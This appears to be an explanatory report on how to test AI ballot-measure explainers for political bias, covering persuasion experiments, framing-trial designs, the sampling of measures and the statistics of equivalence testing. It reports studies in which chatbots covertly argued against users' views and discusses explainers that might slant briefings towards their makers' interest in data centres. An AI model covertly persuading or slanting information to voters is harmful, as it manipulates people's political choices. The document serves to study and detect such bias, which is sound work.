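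Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

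The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion, because a chatbot can't force people to sit through an argument. This is reassuring about a biased chatbot's general influence, but less so about ballot measures, where the voter raises the subject and asks for a full explanation just before deciding. A slanted briefing is covert, like the eight-week treatment, but gets the kind of attention the open conversation got. Its effect could be anywhere between the two, and is probably larger for an obscure bond than for an economic policy that people already have opinions about.

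### Opinion can move when nobody is trying to move it

The evidence on chatbots that only inform is mixed. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares people who had no conversation, people who talked to a model with no instruction to take a side, and people who talked to a model told to argue one. Only the last group's views moved. The estimate for the uninstructed model was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. This is much stronger evidence of no effect than BallotBot's null result, but the study measured movement towards the model's own ideology, not towards a yes or no vote.

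Two other experiments found that supposedly neutral chatbots did influence people. On the liberal topics in the GPT-3.5 experiment, the neutral version shifted both Democrats and Republicans so far in a liberal direction that the liberal version had no further effect. Anyone who compared only those two versions would have concluded that the liberal one had no effect.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes a voice chatbot that discussed whether something had gone too far or not far enough. Compared with a control group, a chatbot that argued "not far enough" moved people's opinions 0.96 points in that direction on an 11-point scale, and one that argued "too far" moved them 0.38 points the other way. A chatbot with no instruction to take a side moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough", almost as large a shift as the "too far" chatbot produced.

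As with deliberative polls, such a shift does not prove bias. These experiments had no independent neutral text with the same information, so they can't show whether learning or slant caused the shift.

### CivicChats and VoteMate

Two newer projects evaluate chatbots built for voters. CivicChats, from the University of Chicago and the Australian National University, answers questions about ballot measures using Ballotpedia and, when needed, a web search. Its developers' introduction, *CivicChats*, describes three modes. The question-and-answer mode explains a measure evenhandedly, the argumentative mode argues against the user's position, and the reflective mode asks what values underlie the position and what would change the user's mind.

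To check the chatbot's behaviour, the team built CivicEval, in which a separate model marks whole conversations against checklists. The standard in question-and-answer mode is that the chatbot should not favour a side, while in the other two modes it should push back openly without manipulating the user. Marking whole conversations is better than marking single answers because a chatbot can start out neutral and become less so as the user reveals a view. The results still depend on one kind of model grader and are subject to the weaknesses of such graders.

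The argumentative mode treats everyone by the same rule but could still shift the total vote. If its arguments change the minds of an equal share of users on each side, the side that is ahead loses support. Suppose 60 of 100 users support a measure and 40 oppose it, and the chatbot changes the minds of 10% on each side. Six people switch to no and four switch to yes, so support falls from 60 to 58.

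The developers are also running a preregistered study that compares the three modes with sources other than chatbots. They will test how well people understand a ballot measure and its trade-offs, how confident they are, how well they justify their position, and whether any effects last a month. The University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes the study as under way, and no results seem to have appeared. These tests would show whether CivicChats helps people think, but showing whether it favours a side would require a separate comparison of yes votes.

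VoteMate is a nonprofit's AI assistant that answers questions about a voter's own ballot, using election data from Democracy Works and sources such as Ballotpedia. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes plans to test whether VoteMate gives people the knowledge they need and how it compares with other tools. In a parallel audit, the researchers will compare VoteMate with leading general models on accuracy, neutrality and which election questions each will answer. This project has not published results yet either.

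The team tested an earlier AI voter guide, based on Ballotpedia's data, with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas in 2024. Users rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with people who used their preferred source of election information, guide users were more likely to say they would vote, felt less hostile to the other party, and chose candidates who better matched their policy preferences.

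A tester could adapt that last metric to ballot measures by asking people, before they read anything, how much they care about issues such as school repairs and state debt. The tester would then check whether a briefing brings their votes closer to those priorities. Someone would have to decide which vote fits which priorities, and the two campaigns might well disagree.

The neutrality audit will be more useful than the users' ratings if its definition of neutrality is good. VoteMate's chief executive and a Ballotpedia director are on the research team, so it would help if the graders had no connection to either organisation and didn't know which system wrote each answer.

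### A trial that could isolate framing

*The AI's Poker Face* comes closest to the right design because it had a control group, a neutral chatbot and an advocate for each side. It lacked a vetted text with the same facts as the neutral chatbot's answers. A tester could add one for the school bond as follows.

The tester first asks the AI explainer for a briefing, corrects any false statements and records those errors separately. Next, someone lists every fact and argument in the briefing. Writers from both campaigns then produce a new version with the same content and about the same length, in an order and wording that both campaigns accept. Two more versions slant the same content, one towards yes and one towards no. Their writers can copy faults that courts have objected to, such as using loaded words and putting minor provisions first, or they can present one side's predictions as fact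 and the other's only as claims.

The experiment randomly assigns each voter to read one version of the briefing or nothing about the bond. If the AI briefing leaves out the $18 billion repayment, every version with the same facts will too, and comparing them will not reveal the omission. A final group therefore reads a vetted briefing that adds the important facts the AI explainer missed. The results below are invented.

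| What the group read | Would vote yes |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the bond | 50% |
| Complete vetted briefing | 51% |
| Vetted briefing with the AI briefing's facts | 54% |
| AI briefing | 57% |
| Same facts, slanted towards yes | 60% |
| Same facts, slanted towards no | 48% |

The AI briefing's readers are 7 points more favourable than people who read nothing. The other groups show where those points come from:

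Information effect = complete vetted briefing − nothing = 51 − 50 = 1

Omission effect = vetted briefing with the AI's facts − complete vetted briefing = 54 − 51 = 3

Framing effect = AI briefing − vetted briefing with the AI's facts = 57 − 54 = 3

One of the 7 points comes from information a voter ought to know. The other 6 come from the briefing's lean towards yes, 3 from what it left out and 3 from how it presented the rest. A developer could fix the omissions by adding facts but would have to rewrite the text to fix the framing.

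The slanted versions test whether the trial could detect a framing effect. They differ by 12 points, so presentation clearly matters to these readers. If both had produced 54%, finding no framing effect for the AI briefing would mean little, because participants might have only skimmed the text. The AI briefing's 3-point effect is half that of the text deliberately slanted towards yes.

Even the vetted briefing has a frame. Researchers who ran a ballot-title experiment, quoted by The Journalist's Resource, thought it impossible to write a "ballot title that truly has no frame." The tester can reduce this problem by having two mixed teams write separate vetted versions. If readers of the two differ by 3 points, a 3-point gap between the AI briefing and either version is not evidence that the AI briefing leans. Yost's *Ballot Initiative Experiment* compared the official wording of a disputed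 Pennsylvania question on emergency powers with a plainer alternative. Because either wording may have a frame, such a test can show that wording matters but not which wording is fairer.

All the texts should look the same, and participants should not know which one they have. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people are harder to persuade when they know a chatbot is trying to persuade them, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a similar effect when they think it is biased. If only the AI briefing carried an AI label, testers could not separate the label's effect from the effect of the framing. To learn how real users react, a tester can put the label on half the copies of each version.

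Ideally, the tester would also show some participants in every group a short list of endorsements. If the framing effect disappears for them, the same briefing may do little harm on a famous proposition but a lot on an obscure one. The tester should also use many AI briefings rather than one.

Participants should report their vote, take a quiz, and say how much each effect of the measure matters to them. The last question would detect changes in priorities that the quiz can't measure. A second survey a month later would show which changes last.

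The slanted versions raise an ethical problem if the measure is real and voters have not yet decided it. In the *Nature* and *Science* experiments, the researchers randomised the direction of persuasion so that the effects would roughly cancel out, and told participants afterwards what they had done. The unequal results for Harris and Trump suggest that the effects may not cancel exactly, even with equal numbers of participants in each direction. A safer approach is to give the slanted texts only to people who can't vote on the measure, such as residents of another state, and show everyone the complete vetted briefing at the end. Participants who can't vote on the measure will know less about local politics, so the framing effect might be somewhat larger than it would be among actual voters.

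## Sampling measures and deciding whether a lean is real

A trial on the school bond can show how an explainer treats one measure. To find out whether it leans in general, a tester needs many measures, and the choice of measures can create an apparent lean or hide a real one.

### Choosing measures that separate three leans

An explainer might favour a yes vote, a political side or a change in the law. If every measure in the sample is a progressive proposal for a new law, a positive coverage gap could come from any of the three.

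Measures on the same subject that point in opposite directions help distinguish a lean on the issue from a lean towards yes. In November 2026, a yes vote meant more abortion rights in Nevada, Virginia and Idaho but fewer in Missouri. Voters sided with abortion rights in all of these states except Idaho (Davis, 2026, *Midterm Elections*). An explainer that favours abortion rights would lean towards no in Missouri and yes in the other three states, while one that favours yes would lean towards yes in all four. Missouri's measure was also a repeal, which is useful because an explainer that prefers existing law should lean against repeals whichever party passed the law.

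A lean toward yes is harder to separate from a lean toward change, because a yes vote nearly always changes something. In Augusta Township, Michigan, a yes vote would uphold a rezoning that local officials had already passed, but it would still lead to a new data centre on farmland. The tester may have to invent measures such as "Should the state keep the school bond it approved last year?", where a yes vote keeps the law as it is.

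Here are invented results for four equal groups of measures.

| Kind of measure | Mean coverage gap |
|---|---|
| Yes is progressive and changes the law | 0.15 |
| Yes is conservative and changes the law | −0.25 |
| Yes is progressive and keeps the law | 0.35 |
| Yes is conservative and keeps the law | −0.05 |

If the leans add together, the tester can separate them:

Lean towards yes = average of all four = 0.05

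Lean towards the progressive side = (progressive average − conservative average) ÷ 2 = (0.25 − (−0.15)) ÷ 2 = 0.20

Lean towards change = (average where yes changes the law − average where yes keeps it) ÷ 2 = (−0.05 − 0.15) ÷ 2 = −0.10

This explainer's answers mainly favour the progressive side and, less strongly, existing law. A tester who used only the first two groups would have found an average of −0.05 and might have reported a slight lean towards "no".

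Measures that split the parties, such as Proposition 33, belong in a separate group, and the tester should record who supports and opposes each one.

The tester should also choose measures by a rule, because anyone looking for bad briefings can find ten. *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (Treisman, 2026) reports that American voters considered 146 statewide measures in the 2026 cycle. A tester could sort all of these into groups and draw some at random from each. The sample should also include some local measures.

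### Measures that affect the explainer's maker

Companies that make AI models need data centres to run them, and in 2026 many towns voted on whether to allow them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local measures on November 3. Voters approved 27 that limited or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that favoured them. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement.

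A yes vote restricted or opposed data centres in 28 places and supported them in 13. Suppose an explainer favours data centres with a coverage gap of 0.20 on every measure, towards no in the 28 and towards yes in the 13. Its average gap would be −0.07, which looks like a small lean towards no. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a results tracker, avoids this problem by coding each measure's outcomes as "Restrict" or "Allow" and recording separately which one a yes vote supports. A tester who did the same would find the full 0.20 gap in favour of data centres.

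These measures also divide the parties less than most ballot measures do. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* quotes a Wisconsin poll in which 62% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said that the costs of data centres outweigh the benefits. A strong lean towards data centres would therefore be hard to explain as ordinary partisanship.

AI companies have a clear interest in votes on data centres. *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout* (Gil, 2026) reported that, two days after the vote, OpenAI promised to limit its nondisclosure agreements with public officials and to cover the electricity costs of future data centres it owns and operates. The Ohio votes affected projects for Amazon and Meta, according to Law360's *Ohio Voters Limit Data Centers In Ballot Question Test*. Since nearly every leading developer wants more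 data centres, comparing one company's explainer with another's might not reveal a shared bias. A better test would compare each explainer's briefings on data centres with its briefings on an invented factory that uses the same land, water and electricity.

Proposals to regulate AI companies directly had less success reaching the ballot. In December 2025, OpenAI filed a California initiative on chatbots and children to compete with one by Common Sense Media, a children's safety group. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's proposal largely reflected existing law, while the rival included new bans. The two sides merged their efforts in January. By February 12, OpenAI had decided not to go ahead, according to Encode AI and Fairplay (2026), two groups that opposed the initiative.

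In notices to county officials, Hackeling (*Initiative*, 2026) confirmed that initiatives from OpenAI and Common Sense Media had failed for lack of signatures, as had a third that would have regulated certain nonprofit research organisations and their for-profit affiliates. Californian Alexander Oldham withdrew two more. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026) describes Oldham as the stepbrother of a senior Anthropic employee, though Oldham says he wrote the proposals himself with legal help from chatbots. A proposed statewide data centre ban in Ohio also fell short of the roughly 413,000 signatures it needed, according to The Vindicator's *Voter issue on banning data centers in Ohio falls short of signatures* (2026).

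The failed initiatives still make good test material because they are real legal texts with no election results to influence a model. Some would also have affected rival companies differently. Forlini (2026) reported in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that when California's legislature passed its own chatbot law in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part in the negotiations, and Anthropic secured an exemption because it does not allow users under 18. If ChatGPT gave more space than Claude to the arguments against a similar ballot measure, but the two treated unrelated measures alike, that would suggest a conflict of interest, though it would not show whether anyone had intended it.

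### Varying the request

For each measure, the tester can vary the request in four ways:

- The wording can be neutral or come from one side, such as "school bond", "school repair bond" and "$10 billion debt measure".
- The user can give no personal details, mention a child at a school with a leaking roof, or mention being a retired taxpayer.
- The request can be in English or Spanish.
- Web search can be on or off. With search off, the tester should supply the official guide, because the model may know nothing about a new measure.

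Combining all of these gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 versions. With 40 measures and five runs of each version, that is 7,200 briefings. A smaller design starts with one standard request and changes one thing at a time, which needs 7 versions and 1,400 briefings. But it would miss problems that appear only in combination. For example, a Spanish request might get a fair briefing when the explainer uses the official guide, but a slanted one when a web search finds only one campaign's Spanish pages. A reasonable compromise is to change most things one at a time but test every combination of language and search.

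The tester should compare versions of a request measure by measure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this for comparing two models, and the same logic applies to two versions of a request. Suppose coverage gaps vary across measures with a standard deviation of 0.40 in both English and Spanish, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. With 40 measures, the average difference between the languages has a standard error of 0.04 if the tester subtracts one gap from the other for each measure. Treating the two sets as unrelated would give a standard error of 0.09 from the same briefings.

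### Repeated runs are not new measures

An explainer can answer the same request with different briefings, so the tester should run each request several times. Miller, who works at Anthropic, advises against reducing this variation by changing the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, because that also changes its behaviour. The tester should use the normal setting because that is what voters will use.

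Repeating a request about one measure gives a better estimate of how the explainer treats that measure, but almost no information about how it treats others. After 200 briefings on the school bond, a tester would have a precise estimate of the average gap on the bond, but still a sample of only one measure.

Miller's formula shows how much repeated runs help:

Standard error = √[(variance between measures + variance between runs ÷ runs per measure) ÷ number of measures]

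Suppose the explainer's long-run gap varies between measures with a standard deviation of 0.38, and individual runs on one measure vary around that measure's gap with a standard deviation of 0.28.

| Design | Briefings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 measures, 1 run each | 40 | 0.075 |
| 40 measures, 5 runs each | 200 | 0.063 |
| 40 measures, 20 runs each | 800 | 0.061 |
| 200 measures, 1 run each | 200 | 0.033 |

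Going from one run per measure to five helps somewhat, but the next 600 briefings add very little. Spreading 200 briefings over 200 measures instead of 40 cuts the standard error nearly in half.

A common mistake is to run 40 measures five times each and analyse the results as 200 independent briefings. This gives a standard error of 0.033 when the correct figure is 0.063. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring models' cultural values, explains the problem with a quantity called the design effect:

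Design effect = 1 + correlation between runs on the same measure × (runs per measure − 1)

In the example, the correlation is 0.65, so the design effect is 1 + 0.65 × 4, or 3.6. The 200 briefings provide about as much information as 56 briefings on 56 different measures. The simplest correction is to average the five runs and analyse one score per measure.

Miller found that correcting for related questions can greatly increase the standard error. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. On a mathematics test that repeated the same problems in several languages, it was nearly twice as large. English and Spanish briefings on one proposition should therefore count as one measure too.

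Some measures are too similar to count separately. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, four of the 41 data centre measures were rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, that opponents had challenged together because they concerned the same $6 billion project. The explainer would probably find the same web pages and repeat the same arguments for all four.

The correction does not always change the conclusion. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues combined 116 survey questions with up to 2,700 user biographies to test whether a user's stated biography affected models' answers. Their main findings held when they allowed for correlation between answers to the same question and between answers to the same biography.

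### Updates, refusals and results the model already knows

Companies may update their models during a campaign, so a briefing from September may not represent what voters get in November. The tester should save the date and model version with every briefing and rerun a fixed set of requests each week. Briefings could also change because campaigns publish more pages online. To tell these causes apart, the tester can run each request once with live search and once with documents saved at the start. If only the live briefings change, the cause is probably new search results.

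Refusals need their own column in the results. A refusal includes no claims from either side, so if it were scored, its coverage gap would be zero, and an explainer that refused everything would look perfectly neutral. Leaving refusals out can also mislead. Suppose an explainer answers on 36 of 40 measures with an average gap of 0.03. If the four missing briefings would all have had gaps of 0.50, the average for all 40 would be 0.08, and if their gaps would all have been −0.50, it would be −0.02. The tester can report this range, along with the kinds of measure the explainer refuses to discuss. An explainer that explains tax increases but refuses to explain abortion bans is treating voters differently, even if every briefing it writes is fair.

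The tester should analyse past and undecided measures separately, because a model may know how past measures turned out. Two data centre measures in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota, were still awaiting votes in December 2026, so no model trained before then could have learned their results in training. After a vote, even a model trained earlier can find the result through web search, so the tester should save the briefings before the vote.

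### Testing whether a lean is small enough

Suppose a tester has scored 40 measures, averaging five runs for each. The mean coverage gap is 0.03 and the standard deviation across measures is 0.40. The standard error is 0.40 ÷ √40, or 0.063, and the 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.16. The interval includes zero, so the tester has not found a lean. This doesn't show that the explainer is neutral, because the interval also includes 0.15, and a very small study would nearly always produce an interval that includes zero.

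An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first sets a margin, the largest average lean that would be acceptable, and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. This takes two one-sided tests, each with a 5% chance of error. The explainer passes both if the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin:

90% interval = 0.03 ± 1.685 × 0.063 = about −0.08 to 0.14

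The explainer passes with a margin of 0.15 but fails with a margin of 0.10, because the interval extends to 0.14. Failing means that the tester can't rule out a lean larger than 0.10 from these data. It doesn't prove that the explainer leans. If the tester had wrongly counted the 200 briefings as independent, the interval would have been about −0.03 to 0.09, and the explainer would have passed with either margin.

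No explainer with this much variation could pass the stricter test, with its margin of 0.10, on 40 measures. The interval extends 0.107 on either side of the mean, so it would exceed that margin even if the mean were zero. With the wider margin, a perfectly neutral explainer would pass only about half the time. To give a perfectly neutral explainer an 80% chance of passing the stricter test, the tester would need about 140 measures, almost as many as there are statewide measures in the whole country in 2026.

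The pass at 0.15 is also fairly fragile. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that standard intervals are often too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions, even when the analysis corrects for related questions. They mostly studied right-or-wrong answers, so the problem may be smaller for coverage gaps averaged over five runs. But if the interval were only an eighth wider, the explainer would fail. The tester could check the result with the Bayesian methods Bowyer and colleagues recommend.

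### Who chooses the margin

The choice between a margin of 0.10 and 0.15 depends on how much unfairness people are willing to accept, which statistics can't determine. In the school bond inventory, adding or removing one yes claim changes the coverage gap by 0.125, and one no claim changes it by 0.17. A margin of 0.15 therefore allows an average imbalance of roughly one main argument per briefing, and a campaign might reasonably object if the missing argument was its best one.

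The tester should publish the margin before collecting any briefings. Someone who has already seen the interval end at 0.14 can choose a margin of 0.15 to pass the explainer or 0.10 to fail it, and defend either choice. The explainer's developer has a reason to prefer a wide margin, so it would be better for someone else to choose it after asking both campaigns.

An explainer can pass a strict margin on the average and still lean strongly on individual measures, because opposite leans cancel out. If it has a gap of 0.40 on 20 progressive measures and −0.40 on 20 conservative ones, its average is zero and its standard deviation is about 0.40, much like the example. The tester should therefore apply the equivalence test to the progressive lean and the lean towards change as well as to the lean towards yes.

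The leans could also follow no pattern. If the long-run gaps in the example follow a bell curve, about four in ten measures would have a gap larger than 0.30 in either direction. The explainer could pass a test of its average gap and still give many voters a lopsided briefing on the measure they asked about. Reporting the share of measures with large gaps would reveal this.

### How many voters an experiment needs

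Testing an explainer's effect on votes takes far more data, because each participant supplies only a yes or a no. Suppose about 730 people read the AI briefing and another 730 read a vetted one, roughly the size of BallotBot's two groups at the start. The standard error of the difference in their yes shares is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 730 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 730) = 0.026

The 95% interval therefore extends about 5 percentage points on either side of the estimate. Even if the two groups voted exactly alike, the tester couldn't use an equivalence test to rule out a 4-point effect, which is larger than the margin by which many ballot measures pass or fail.

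The next table shows how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test.

| Margin | People per group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,700 |
| 3 points | 4,800 |
| 2 points | 10,700 |
| 1 point | 42,800 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of people. For the 2-point margin, the calculation is:

People per group = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ 0.02² = about 10,700

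The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate of each one-sided test, and the 1.282 from the 80% chance of passing. The calculation assumes that about half of people vote yes, that the briefing has no true effect compared with the vetted text, and that the tester does not adjust for participants' other characteristics.

The second assumption matters most. If the AI briefing really moved votes by 1 point, which is within the margin, each group would need about 31,000 people. Adjusting for participants' characteristics lowers the number needed. If their voting intentions before they read anything explained half of the variation in their final votes, about 5,400 people per group would be enough. The tester should therefore always ask about those intentions first. The tester would also need to recruit extra people to allow for dropout, since only 62% of BallotBot's participants later reported whether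 and how they had voted.

The right margin for votes is also a value judgement. If 10% of voters read a briefing that moves them by 5 points, the result changes by only half a point, so someone concerned about election outcomes might accept a wide margin. Someone who thinks each reader is entitled to a fair explanation would want a narrower one, however few readers there are.

All these numbers apply to a single measure. A tester who had 21,400 people read about the school bond would still learn little about how the explainer affects votes on rent control. A tester with a fixed number of participants would usually do better to divide them among many measures and estimate the average effect, then run one large experiment on any measure where the briefing's text appears to lean badly.
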